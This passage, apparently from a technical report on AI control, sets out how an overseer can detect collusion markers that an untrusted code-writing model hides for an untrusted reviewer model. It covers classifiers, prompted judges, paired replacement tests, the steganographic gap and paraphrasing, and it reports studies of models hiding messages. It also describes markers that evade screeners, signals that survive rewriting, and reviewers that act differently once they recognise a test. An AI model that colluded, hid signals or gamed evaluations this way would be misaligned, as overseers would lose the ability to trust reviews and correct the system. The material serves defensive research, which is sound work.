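Wang and colleagues' full system also looks up the words of a text in ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense relations, and gives the results to the detector. Their example is a sentence in which Steve Jobs presents the iPhone 5. It reads well, but Jobs died in October 2011 and the phone came out in September 2012. They report that the added knowledge improved several existing detectors. A marker screener could use the task description and the rest of the project as its outside information.

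### Holding out a whole family of markers

The central weakness of a trained classifier is that it learns from markers the overseer invents. If all the overseer's examples are birds' names in code, the classifier may learn to find birds' names very well, including ones it has never seen, and still miss a marker such as two blank lines before the last paragraph. Testing it on more birds' names would not reveal this failure.

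The important test is on a family of markers left out of training. If the families are naming, formatting and phrasing, the overseer trains three classifiers, each on two of the families, and tests each one on the third. The overseer reports the true-positive rate for each held-out family at the same false-positive rate. The lowest of the three rates is the most useful for planning, since a colluding sender could use any kind of marker, including one nobody has thought of.

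Ghanem's plan includes a version of this rule, in which training and testing never share an encoding. The rule is necessary but too loose for markers, because a classifier could learn to catch `heron` and `osprey` in the same way even though they are different signals.

The general detector by Bai and colleagues shows how much performance falls on unfamiliar material. They trained it on film reviews with arithmetic coding, tweets with Huffman coding, and ordinary sentences from both sources.

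| Test texts | Hiding scheme | New to the detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Arithmetic coding | Nothing | 93.5% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews | ADG | The scheme | 89.8% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews | Discop | The scheme | 76.2% | 5.3% |
| News | Arithmetic coding | The kind of text | 74.4% | 12.4% |
| A set called Commonsense | Arithmetic coding | The kind of text | 71.0% | 22.5% |

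Detection fell by 4 points in one case and 17 in the other when the scheme was new. It fell by around 20 points when the kind of text was new, and false alarms also rose, up to four times as many on the Commonsense set. A trained classifier therefore also needs a separate threshold for each kind of work.

The film-review figures may be somewhat too good, because some of the test sentences may have been in the detector's training data. The collection had 10,000 sentences of each type, and the detector trained on 10,000 of each type it used. But it did about as well on a second collection of film reviews.

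The losses in this table probably understate the loss on a new family of markers. All of the schemes worked by influencing which words GPT-2 wrote, so switching between them is more like changing which bird's name serves as the marker than like replacing names with blank lines. If the detector mostly recognised GPT-2's style, the table shows how well that skill carries over to new texts, not whether the detector would notice an unfamiliar signal.

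Bai and colleagues concluded that a general detector needs varied training data. They chose film reviews because these were the most diverse texts, and added tweets so that the detector would also learn from short ones. The overseer can similarly train on many families of markers, with many variants of each. He could prompt the sender for some, since a capable model may produce kinds that he would not think of. But a colluding sender could leave out the kind it uses, so its suggestions can only supplement his own list.

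A test needs enough different markers as well as enough outputs. If a classifier catches 60% of 300 marked outputs, the margin of error is about 5 or 6 points either way. But if all 300 outputs contain `heron`, the overseer has tested only one marker. The uncertainty about other markers depends on how many different ones he tried. With 30 different markers, the margin is about 17 points, however many outputs contain each.

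A text classifier cannot tell a planted use of the word `heron` from an innocent one in the same place, however much it is tested. From invented examples, it can learn which features look like something people would plant, but not which features another model would act on.

### Asking the trusted model

A *prompted judge* is a language model that follows instructions to assess a text, without being trained specifically for the task. The overseer can use one immediately and change what it looks for by editing the instructions.

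One useful instruction is to list every choice in the submission that the task does not explain. The screener receives the task description, the existing files and the submission, and checks the names, layout and wording. For a variable named `heron`, it might report that the variable holds an order's total price, that nothing in the project refers to herons, and that similar variables have names like `total`. If the task description mentions a new supplier called Heron, the screener should leave the name off the list.

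*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) gives a general form of this idea. It suggests looking for hidden messages by checking whether what the agents write is *grounded*, meaning that it rests on harmless knowledge they have a reason to refer to. It also distinguishes monitors that see only the messages from monitors that can inspect each agent's internal state. Grounding is much easier to check with access to that state. A screener that sees only the submission has to guess whether the shop deals with a firm called Heron, so the overseer should give it everything the sender received.

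The screener should look for explanations in the task and the earlier files. It should treat explanations in the submission itself with caution, because the sender writes the comments in its own code, so a comment that explains a strange name is also suspect.

The list is more practical than a score because it tells the overseer which feature to examine, and he can often dismiss an entry at a glance. However, a short list does not lower the threshold for statistical significance, because the screener picked its entries after going through everything in the file. Suppose it lists five choices, including `heron`, which has 10 bits of surprise. If those five had been the only candidates, each would need about 9 bits to be significant at the 1% level, and `heron` would pass. Since the screener searched the whole file, the stricter requirement still applies. The short list does reduce the correction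 for any later test that uses new evidence. If the overseer checks whether the reader's verdict depends on each of the five features, he has to correct for only five tests instead of a million.

The other common instruction is to give a number, such as a suspicion score from 0 to 10. These numbers have no fixed meaning. One model may give most clean files a 2 and another a 6, so the overseer has to set the threshold on clean outputs, as with any other score. Whole-number scores also limit the thresholds available. If 3% of clean outputs score 8 or more and 0.4% score 9 or more, the overseer can't get a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. Averaging the scores from several runs gives finer steps but takes more compute.

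Calibration cannot help a judge that does not distinguish text with a hidden message from ordinary text. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Llama-7B without fine-tuning classified 95.8% of tweets with arithmetic coding and about 96% of ordinary tweets as hiding a message.

Examples in the prompt help to some extent. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used ChatGPT as a *few-shot* judge, with up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt before the sentence to classify. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, this method's accuracy with 32 examples ranged from 48.7% to 70.0% across the nine test collections. It tended to flag too many sentences, with false-positive rates between about 30% and 71%.

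Those figures are also dated, because they come from ChatGPT in 2023. The small models an overseer might trust today could well do better. The task was also odd for a prompted judge. Most of the sentences were short and had no context, so the judge had no task description to check them against.

The wording of the question can matter as much as the examples. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned two models with eight different prompts and tested them on tweets. Accuracy for Bloomz, a model of about seven billion parameters, ranged from 50% to 75% and was lowest when the prompt had no question and the labels were 0 and 1. Llama-7B was steadier, at 79% to 81%. But neither model gave usable answers when the labels were "stega" and "cover". They advise using natural language and labels with clearly opposed meanings, such as yes and no. An overseer should try several wordings on invented markers before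 relying on one.

Few-shot examples bring back the problem of invented labels. If the prompt shows three odd variable names, the judge may focus on names and give less weight to layout. The overseer can test for this as with a classifier, by leaving one family of markers out of the examples and measuring how often the judge still finds it. A prompt without examples avoids this bias, but the judge must then infer what a marker might look like.

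Motwani and colleagues tested language models up to GPT-4 and concluded that the models' ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable prompted overseers to catch them. If this also holds for markers, a screener weaker than the sender would be at an even greater disadvantage, although a marker that is a plainly odd name is easier to catch than a hidden message.

### The objection to judging by appearance

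Trained classifiers and prompted judges mostly respond to how a text looks, so they can miss a marker made of ordinary words or flag strange text that contains no marker.

Bai and colleagues analysed their detectors' errors and found that the detectors relied largely on how fluent and sensible a text was. Among sentences of the same length, the detectors mislabelled the more fluent ones more often. In one set of sample tweets, the detector missed "Bit worried my poor pup", which hid a message, and flagged "Yay", which did not. Accuracy was below 80% for sentences of fewer than 10 tokens but at least 90% for those of more than 20. As with perplexity, extra length helps only when the hidden message affects the whole text, so it would not make a single marker in a long file easier to detect.

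Bai and colleagues argue that a text's appearance is still informative, because the more closely a hiding scheme imitates the statistics of natural text, the less sensible its sentences tend to be. A person can often spot these sentences even when a statistical detector misses them. This argument depends on the text coming from a weak model like GPT-2, which often writes sentences that don't make sense. A capable model can write a sensible submission and still use `subtotal` instead of `total` as a marker. A judge that looks only at appearance will not find that marker, because nothing in the text looks odd.

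A defender of these methods could accept all of this and reply that a first screen only has to improve the odds. Suppose the shop produces 100,000 submissions, and the overseer can test the reader's reaction to only 5,000 of them. If he picks these at random, each marked submission has a 5% chance of being tested. If he picks those flagged by a screener with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance rises to 60%. Even a poor screener, with a true-positive rate of 15% at the same false-positive rate, would triple the chance.

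Screening also takes little computing time. The 2018 network by Yang and colleagues took 5 to 10 milliseconds per poem, and Bai and colleagues trained their general detector in nine hours on one graphics card. If the screener is no better than chance at finding a particular marker, testing the flagged submissions is like testing a random sample, and the overseer has lost only a little computing time.

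This reply fails if he treats unflagged submissions as safe. A marker that looks ordinary will stay below the threshold, and a screener biased towards odd text may miss such markers more often than random selection would. He can guard against this by reserving part of his budget for a random sample. If he tests 4,000 flagged submissions and 1,000 random ones, each ordinary-looking marker has about a 1% chance of being tested. If 100 submissions contain such markers, he has about a 63% chance of testing at least one of them. The random sample also gives him some idea of what the screener is missing.

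Repeated use of a marker improves the odds of detection less than a simple calculation would suggest. If a screener catches 20% of marked outputs and its misses are independent, it has about a 93% chance of catching at least one of 12. But the misses are not independent if all 12 outputs contain the same marker, because a judge that doesn't flag a phrase the first time probably won't flag it the twelfth time either. Running different kinds of screener on the same outputs is more likely to help, because a phrase that a prompted judge doesn't flag may still stand out in a count of phrase frequencies.

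## Testing whether a suspected marker changes the reader's verdict

A screener can flag `heron` as a strange name for an order total, but the name is a marker only if the reviewing copy treats it as a reason to approve. The overseer can test which of the flagged features change the reviewing copy's verdict without knowing what any of them mean.

This experiment can also expose markers that leave no trace in the text, because it adds the reader's reaction as evidence. The total variation bound limits only what anyone can learn from the output alone. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* points out that even a single hidden bit can have a large measurable effect if a decision depends on it.

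### Replacing one feature

The overseer takes a submission that contains the variable `heron` and has a simple program rename it to `total` throughout. One copy of the reader judges the original, and another copy judges the renamed version in a separate session. He repeats this for many submissions and counts the pairs in which the verdicts differ.

The replacement should do the same job as the original and be unremarkable. In the report with two blank lines before its last paragraph, the replacement would be one blank line. The name `total` could also happen to be a signal, so it is safer to draw each replacement at random from several common names. If a submission might contain two markers, replacing only one may not change the verdict, so the overseer should also try replacing every feature on the screener's list at once.

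Submissions with known faults are the most informative because the reader should reject them unless something changes its verdict. It will approve good code with or without a marker.

If only 12 submissions contain `heron`, the overseer can get more pairs by inserting the name into other submissions. This works if the reader responds to the name wherever it appears. But if the reader responds to it only in certain contexts, inserting it elsewhere may have no effect, and the 12 original submissions are better evidence.

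*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of test to look for hidden biases in language models that screen job applicants, loan applications and university admissions. A separate model read 30 applications for each task and listed attributes that might influence a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's answers. For each attribute, the researchers made one version of an application that emphasised it and one that removed or reduced it. They then compared the accept-or-reject decisions on the two versions, using 766 to 2,500 applications.

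In one example, adding a sentence about religious affiliation changed a loan decision by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, even though the financial details were identical. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion as a reason. So an overseer can't replace the experiment by asking the reader to explain its verdicts.

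### Counting the changed verdicts

Suppose the overseer tests 200 pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Renamed version approved | Renamed version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Version with `heron` approved | 150 | 18 |
| Version with `heron` rejected | 2 | 30 |

The verdict stayed the same in 180 pairs, so only the other 20 can show a difference between the versions. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a few verdicts would change even if the name had no effect. But those changes would be equally likely to go either way, like coin tosses. *McNemar's test* gives the probability that 20 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 2.

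For n changed pairs, of which m went in the less common direction, the exact two-sided probability is

p = 2 × Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to m and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If the split is exactly even, p is 1.) With n = 20 and m = 2, the sum is (1 + 20 + 190) / 1,048,576, which gives p ≈ 0.0004. If `heron` was one of five features on the screener's list, multiplying by five gives 0.002, which is still strong evidence.

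Twelve original submissions can be enough if the reader nearly always follows the marker. If 10 of the 12 verdicts move from "approve" to "reject" and none moves the other way, p is about 0.002, or just under 0.01 after correcting for five features.

In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that the exact test is stricter than necessary. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, its actual rate never exceeded 3.7% in their 9,595 scenarios. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. In the example, this lowers p from 0.0004 to about 0.0002. The mid-p version's false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, but this isn't guaranteed in general, so an overseer using a much stricter threshold may prefer the exact test.

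Detecting a weaker effect takes many more pairs. In a separate set of scenarios, the mid-p version needed about 43 pairs on average for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point difference between the two rates, and about 104 for a 15-point difference. Fagerland and his co-authors warn against planning a study from these averages, because the number needed depends heavily on the case.

The overseer also has to decide in advance when to stop testing. If he recalculates p after every pair and stops as soon as it looks significant, he will get too many false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues tested in stages, with thresholds that started very strict and relaxed as data accumulated. They also dropped attributes that had little chance of reaching significance. These rules cut the cost of full testing by about a third.

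### Features nobody suspects

A small p shows that the replacement affected the verdicts, but the cause might be the editing rather than the loss of `heron`. As a control, the overseer replaces a name that nobody suspects in the same 200 submissions, for example changing `basket` to `cart`. If five verdicts move from "approve" to "reject" and four move the other way, editing alone has little effect. If 17 move to "reject" and three move to "approve", the reader apparently reacts to renaming in general, and the earlier result is much weaker evidence that `heron` is a marker.

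He can also change `heron` to `osprey`. If the reader still approves, it may be responding to bird names or odd names in general. If it rejects about as often as it did with `total`, the effect is specific to `heron`.

The direction of the change is also informative. An honest reviewer should slightly prefer clear names, so replacing `heron` with `total` should gain a few approvals. In the example, the replacement instead caused a net loss of 16 approvals.

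Even a specific effect in the suspicious direction doesn't prove that the sender and reader are colluding. Arcuschin and colleagues found biases in hiring decisions that shifted acceptance rates by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, though nobody had planted a signal in those applications. The net loss of 16 approvals in 200 is 8 points, not far above that range.

Which verdicts changed is more important. Suppose 20 of the 200 submissions have serious faults, and all 18 lost approvals are among them. The name then reverses the verdict on nearly every submission that the reader should reject, as a marker would. If the 18 are mostly borderline cases, an ordinary bias is more likely. In either case, the overseer can remove the name from future submissions before review, since it should not influence the reader.

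### Verdicts already on record

The overseer can also look for a connection between features and verdicts in the shop's existing records, without showing the reader anything new. Ghanem proposes measuring this connection with *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. He has published a design for this test but no results.

For a feature X and a verdict Y, the mutual information is

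I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over every combination of values. It is zero if the feature and the verdict are independent. Suppose the records cover 400 submissions, of which 40 contain `heron`. The reader approved 38 of those 40 (95%) and 252 of the other 360 (70%). The mutual information is then about 0.027 bits.

The estimate of 0.027 bits means little by itself, because chance differences make the estimate slightly positive even when the marker and the verdicts are unrelated. A *permutation test* measures how often chance alone would produce an estimate this large. The overseer keeps the submissions fixed, randomly shuffles the 400 verdicts among them and recalculates the estimate. He repeats this thousands of times and counts how many shuffles give at least 0.027 bits. Here about 3 in 10,000 would, and the average would be about 0.002 bits.

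Ghanem plans to estimate mutual information with a neural network, which could handle more complicated outputs than a yes-or-no feature. Such estimates are biased when data are limited, so he would set the threshold by running the same estimator on control data.

This method can give a false positive if the feature tends to appear in good work. If the sender uses `heron` mostly in simple tasks, and simple tasks usually deserve approval, the records will show a connection even if the reader ignores the name. Shuffling verdicts only among similar tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The paired test avoids it by comparing two versions of otherwise identical code. However, the records come from real reviews, so the reader had no test to notice.

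### Comparing the reader with another model

Some features would sway any reviewer. For example, a confident note about thorough testing might win approval even from models that share no convention with the sender. To separate such effects from a private signal, the overseer can compare the intended reader (the Receiver) with a Sentinel, a model of similar ability that doesn't know the convention. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* measures the difference between the two as the *steganographic gap*.

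The measure starts from *usable information*, which is how much better a model can do a task when it has the text. The overseer chooses a task with known answers and a way to score responses, such as the share that are correct. Let U(X) be the best average score the model can reach from background information X alone, and U(X, Z) the best it can reach when it also sees the text Z. The usable information is

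I = U(X, Z) − U(X).

A text in French contains no usable information for a model that can't read French, whatever facts are in it. The steganographic gap is the Receiver's usable information minus the Sentinel's:

Δ = I_R − I_S.

If the score is accuracy, Δ is in percentage points. Dividing by the Receiver's usable information gives the normalised gap,

Δ / I_R = 1 − I_S / I_R,

which has a maximum of 1. When both Δ and I_R are positive, it is the share of the Receiver's usable information that the Sentinel can't get at.

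The choice of task is critical because a marker makes the reader worse at judging whether code works, which is the obvious task for a code reviewer. A more suitable task for the web shop might be to predict the original reader's verdicts, since the shop has those on record.

Suppose a fresh copy of the reader and a comparison model each predict 60% of the verdicts correctly from the task description alone. When they also see the submission, the copy reaches 90% and the comparison model 75%. The submission therefore gives the copy 30 points of usable information and the comparison model 15, so the gap is 15 points and the normalised gap is 0.5. Some of this gap could come from preferences the copy shares with the reader, which should help it predict the reader's verdicts. The overseer can replace `heron` and repeat the measurement to see whether the gap shrinks.

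### Codewords and a signal anyone can read

The researchers who proposed the gap tested it on models they had trained to use codewords. The models had to follow a series of coin flips and give the final result. One model reasoned in ordinary words. Another wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and a third could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails. The researchers then measured how much each model's accuracy improved when it read another's reasoning.

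| Receiver, whose reasoning both models read | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No codewords | 0.92 |
| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Two codewords | No codewords | 0.70 |
| No codewords | No codewords | 0.01 |

In the pairing with the largest gap, reading the reasoning improved the Receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the Sentinel's by only about 4. When the Receiver and the Sentinel were the same model, the gap was close to zero, as expected. The gaps of 0.29 and 0.70 are harder to predict, because they differ even though each time there were two codewords the Sentinel had not learned, so counting unknown codewords is a poor substitute for measuring what the Sentinel can use.

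These results show that the measure responds to a private code, but the experiments were quite different from the web shop's problem. The codewords were conspicuous, the researchers had trained the models to use them, and the overseer had the same task the models were reasoning about.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* also describes a signal that any capable model could read. The researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, without mentioning nationality. The model then used the summary to decide on each loan. Nationality determined the correct answer in the training data, so the tone revealed the decision.

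Neither of the two tasks tested produced a positive gap. In guessing the applicant's nationality, neither the trained model nor the original, untrained version gained anything from the summary, so the gap was zero. In predicting the loan decision, both reached about 88% accuracy, but the untrained model started lower and so gained about twice as much, which made the normalised gap −1.00.

A persuasive tone could still get bad code approved in the web shop. The steganographic gap would miss this effect because the tone works on everyone, but a paired test that replaced the tone with neutral wording could find it. The two tests measure different things, so the overseer has reason to use both.

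### Rewriting the whole text

If the screener flags no particular marker, the overseer could have a trusted model rewrite the entire submission and see whether the reader's verdict changes. This doesn't require finding the marker first, but it has the same two weaknesses as Anthropic's paraphrasing test, since the marker may survive and the content may change in the rewrite.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* reports an experiment on both problems. The researchers trained models to hide an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six ways. Two used layout, two used wording or sentence structure, and two used meaning, such as presenting the same facts favourably or unfavourably. The trained reader recovered the right decision from the original summaries every time. The financial details alone gave the right decision about 70% of the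 time.

A gentle rewrite left the reader's accuracy at 84% or more for five of the six signals. A more aggressive rewrite cut accuracy to between 38% and 74% for the layout and wording signals, but accuracy stayed at 95% and 100% for the two signals carried by the text's meaning. Any rewrite that preserves the meaning perfectly will preserve those two signals. An unchanged verdict after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that a text had no marker.

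The aggressive rewrite also damaged 16% of the summaries in the researchers' sample, compared with 3% for the gentle one. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. Other rewrites left out exact figures or overstated how long someone had been employed.

The researchers tested a model on 2,000 summaries with no hidden signal to see whether such errors affected its decisions. After the aggressive rewrite, its accuracy fell from 67% to 59% on applications that deserved rejection and rose from 71% to 74% on those that deserved approval. The rewriting had removed some of the reasons for rejection. An overseer who saw only the changed verdicts might have wrongly suspected a marker.

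The steganographic gap was positive for all six signals, ranging from 27 to 52 points. But one of the largest gaps was overstated because the comparison model had learned from short bullet-point summaries and did badly on long ones. When the researchers had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%. A comparison model that is simply weaker than the reader can also produce a false gap.

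Replacing a single feature is much less likely to damage the content, but the edited version still needs checking. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to discard attributes when editing them also changed something else. For code, the overseer can run the same tests on both versions. A remark such as "weather permitting" is harder to check, because it might be a real warning that the tests are unreliable. If so, removing it could reasonably change an honest reader's verdict.

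### Readers that behave differently under test

The steganographic gap works only if the overseer can intercept the text and show it to several models, he can observe their responses without causing harm, and the hidden message takes effect while he is observing. The paired test has much the same requirements. The web shop meets the first two, since a submission is only text and a verdict does nothing until the shop acts on it.

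The shop may not meet the third condition. If the marker is a signal to be lenient with next week's submission, it won't affect this week's verdicts. The effect may also depend on information missing from the test. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* proves that the gap can be zero for a text with a hidden message when the information that activates the message is absent. The overseer should therefore replay each submission with everything the original reader had, including earlier messages, files and the apparent date.

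The same paper proves that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message will leave a gap of zero on all of them. Adding tasks can reduce the number of messages that go undetected, but can't eliminate them. This gives the overseer a reason to test several kinds of reaction, such as whether the reader approves and how severe a fault it reports.

A more serious problem is that the reader may recognise the test. If it then judges every submission on its merits, replacing the marker won't change its verdict. The researchers argue that a Receiver would find it hard to hide the gap this way, because ignoring the text would look suspicious. It would have to do just badly enough to match a Sentinel whose ability it may not know. That argument is weaker for the paired test, where the reader can avoid detection by reviewing the code honestly.

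The overseer can check whether the reader treats the test differently from normal work by replaying some submissions unchanged. The reader probably does if it rejects faulty submissions containing `heron` that it approved during normal work, while its verdicts on other files stay the same. The overseer needs the other files for comparison because verdicts vary a little from run to run.

He can also run the experiment as part of normal work. He sends each version of a new submission to a separate copy of the reader through the usual review system, and the shop acts on only one verdict. If the system assigns the versions at random and both look like ordinary work, neither copy can detect whether the shop will act on its verdict.

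## How detection depends on the capability gap

The overseer has the resources to test the untrusted monitor's reaction to only some of the untrusted model's outputs, and the weaker trusted model chooses most of those. The overseer can't just switch to a more capable model, because theeaker one is trusted largely for its weakness. The overseer therefore needs to know how much that weakness reduces detection.

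A single measure of the capability gap, such as the difference in size or benchmark scores, predicts detection poorly, because a screener can be weaker than the sender in several ways. Using a larger screener doesn't reliably fix all of them.

### What a weaker screener may lack

Suppose again that the sender names the order total `heron`. The screener has to estimate how often the sender would choose such a name without signalling, and detect departures from that baseline. This is easy when the marker is one odd name, but harder when it is a pattern spread over many ordinary words.

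The screener might also try to work out what the marker means to the reader, though it needs only suspicion to raise a flag. If their common training leads the sender and the reader to treat `heron` as a signal, a screener with different training may have no way of knowing this.

Reading seems to depend most on general ability, and noticing depends partly on it. The screener's estimate of what is normal depends heavily on which texts it has learned from, and the knowledge it shares with the sender depends on how closely the two are related.

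### Small models as judges of what is normal

Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that smaller models detected machine-generated text better than bigger ones, even though bigger models usually predict text better. They used 23 models to detect text written by 15 others. Each test mixed 300 passages by people with 300 continuations by a model.

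Their score compares a text x with k slightly altered copies x̃₁ to x̃ₖ, in which another model has replaced some of the words:

d(x) = log p(x) − (1/k) Σ log p(x̃ᵢ),

where p is the probability under the detecting model. A model tends to write text that is more probable than its close variants, so almost any change lowers the probability and d is large. Changes to a person's text matter less, and d is smaller.

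OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on text from GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OPT-6.7B, from the same family but with more than 50 times as many parameters, reached only 0.67 and 0.58. GPT-J-6B scored 0.45 on ChatGPT's text, slightly worse than guessing. Mireshghallah and colleagues also tested three models at different stages of training, and the final version of each was the worst detector.

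The proposed explanation is that models differ in which texts they find typical. A detector gave machine text a higher d than human text only if the model that wrote it was about the detector's size or larger. A small detector can therefore identify text from nearly all the other models, while a large one can identify only text from other large models. The large detector also fits human writing more closely, which further narrows the difference it finds between human and machine text.

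This advantage carries over poorly to the web shop, where the same model writes both the marked and the unmarked submissions. The small detector did well because it gave high scores to many kinds of machine text. It would therefore give high scores to nearly every submission, with or without a marker, and its AUROC for markers could be close to 0.5. The score also covers the whole text, so a single name hardly affects it.

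The result still shows that better prediction doesn't guarantee better detection. Sun and colleagues' test on planted code also supports this, since a very simple model raised far fewer false alarms than Code Llama. Their test is closer to the marker problem because it compared altered code with unaltered code.

The screener's size can matter when it has to rank unusual strings against each other. Suppose a small screener assigns a surprisal of 18 bits to the name of a little-known programming library and 14 bits to `heron`. A larger screener that has learned the library's name assigns it 6 bits and `heron` 14. Calibration cannot help the small screener, because any threshold low enough to catch `heron` also flags the library's name.

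Showing the small screener other project files or the sender's clean outputs can correct that ranking without a larger model, because they contain information about this shop that even a much larger model may lack.

### Noticing without reading

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that noticing a hidden message and reading it are different abilities. They had three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answer ordinary requests while hiding a short phrase in each answer. The models produced 7,200 answers.

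Each model received a rule for hiding the phrase. Some rules specified how to turn the phrase's letters into symbols but not how those symbols should appear in the answer. In several hundred answers, the symbols appeared as patterns in the form of the words.

To test whether a monitor noticed the markers, the researchers gave it the request and the answer, but not the phrase or the rule. The monitor rated each answer from 0 to 10 for how suspicious it looked. The researchers compared these ratings with the monitor's ratings of ordinary answers by the same model to the same requests, so the monitor could not succeed just by recognising machine writing.

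The monitor's AUROC was 0.98 for one pattern that Gemini produced and 0.72 for another that it produced under the same rule.

To measure reading, Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same texts, together with the rule, and asked for the phrase. The results for the same two patterns were:

| | Easily noticed pattern | Less noticeable pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor's AUROC without the rule | 0.98 | 0.72 |
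| Phrases recovered by Gemini | 157 of 158 | 158 of 162 |
| Phrases recovered by GPT | 19 of 158 | 1 of 162 |
| Phrases recovered by Claude | 1 of 158 | 1 of 162 |

Claude and GPT could read very little of either pattern, yet one was almost always conspicuous and the other often was not. A screener's failure to decode a text therefore says little about whether it would have flagged it. (The AUROC figures cover only Gemini's texts, while the other rows include a few from GPT.)

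An overseer should not be too encouraged by the 0.98. Under this rule, a 12-character phrase is 96 bits, while a marker is only one, and fitting that much into a short answer can make the prose stilted. The two groups of answers also came from different mixtures of requests, so the pattern may not account for the whole difference between them.

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at noticing without changing its size, as Bai and colleagues showed with Llama-7B. However, they had labelled examples to train on, and an overseer has no labelled examples of real markers.

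### Reading when the rule is known

The scores of 157, 19 and 1 may not reflect ability alone, because Gemini had written 153 of the 158 texts and a model may find it easier to recover what another copy of itself has hidden. Authorship mattered little when the hiding was more explicit. GPT recovered 43 of 45 phrases from a set of Claude's texts, and Claude recovered 41.

The other two models could also decode the symbols. When the encoded symbols appeared openly in the text, each of the three models recovered at least 86 of 87 phrases in one format and 53 of 56 in another. The other two had trouble only when they had to find the symbols in the wording.

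The researchers examined this difficulty with 72 of Gemini's texts, 12 for each of six patterns. They told Claude and GPT how to extract the symbols and where in the text to look. With this guidance, the number of phrases Claude recovered rose from 5 to 57, and GPT's rose from 16 to 30. GPT recovered 22 phrases it had missed before, but missed eight it had previously recovered.

An overseer could not give a screener all of this help, because the researchers used the hidden phrase itself to find where each message began and ended. The experiment therefore shows how well a model follows directions to a pattern that somebody has already located, which is much easier than discovering one.

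They also tested the two steps separately. Claude copied out the whole symbol sequence correctly in 31 of the 72 texts, and GPT did so in 29. When given the correct symbols, GPT rebuilt the phrase in all 72 cases and Claude in 56. Most of the difficulty was therefore in extracting the symbols accurately.

A short program can do that extraction without mistakes. Tailor and colleagues used one to check every answer for the phrase it was supposed to contain. The program found the phrase in 706 more answers after they added six patterns to its list. It found no matches when they checked 1,500 texts for unrelated phrases, so its accidental match rate for such phrases was probably below 0.2%.

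But the researchers added those patterns only after inspecting the texts, and the program always knew which phrase to look for. Even then, the models recovered 946 phrases that the program could not find and that did not appear openly in the text. A weak screener with such a program can read patterns that much stronger models cannot, but only if someone has put the right pattern on its list.

The three models can't be clearly ranked by ability on this task either. Claude extracted one pattern's symbols correctly in 9 of 12 texts and GPT in only 2, but GPT led 11 to 8 on another pattern. An overseer therefore can't use a model's score on one pattern to predict how well it would read another. The models also may not have had equal time to reason, because their developers offer different controls over reasoning length.

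In a separate evaluation, two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, recovered only 9.3% and 5.4% of phrases, and most of the phrases they recovered appeared openly in the text. But each model was reading its own answers, so many of the failures may have come from hiding the phrase badly.

Even a capable model may rely partly on guesswork to read hidden text. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only four. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49. Gemini was evidently responding to what the text encoded, but it may also have corrected apparent spelling mistakes. A one-bit marker has no spelling to correct, so a model that misreads the pattern would be more likely to get the signal wrong.

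### More reasoning and more training

A weak model can partly compensate by reasoning for longer. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* tested this with the model that wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The comparison models were Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept them reasoning by adding the word "Wait" until they had used a set number of tokens.

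As the comparison models did more reasoning, the steganographic gap (the reader's extra benefit from the text) shrank. They also worked out more often which word stood for which side of the coin, so they seem to have learned to read the code during the extra reasoning.

This works only when the text contains enough information to solve the code. A series of coin flips gives a model many chances to test a guess about what "Sun" means, but one use of `heron` in a submission gives it almost nothing to test, however long it reasons. Long reasoning would be more useful on a batch of submissions with their verdicts, because the screener could check whether submissions with a suspected feature tend to be approved.

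The compute required is manageable if the overseer reserves long reasoning for suspicious cases. Suppose a quick screen takes one unit of compute per submission and long reasoning takes ten. Screening 100,000 submissions and then reasoning at length about 5,000 of them takes 150,000 units, compared with a million for reasoning at length about all of them. However, long reasoning can't catch markers that the quick screen misses, because those submissions never reach the second stage.

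Training can also teach a small model to read a particular code. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite texts written by the model that used four codewords. They rewarded it when the comparison model benefited nearly as much from the rewritten text as the reader did, and penalised it when its rewrites changed the reader's answers. This almost eliminated the gap, because the comparison model could now use information that had helped only the reader.

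The web shop's overseer can run copies of the reader, so he could provide similar feedback. But he would need a task like the coin-flip one, where from the start the hidden information made a measurable difference and there were enough examples.

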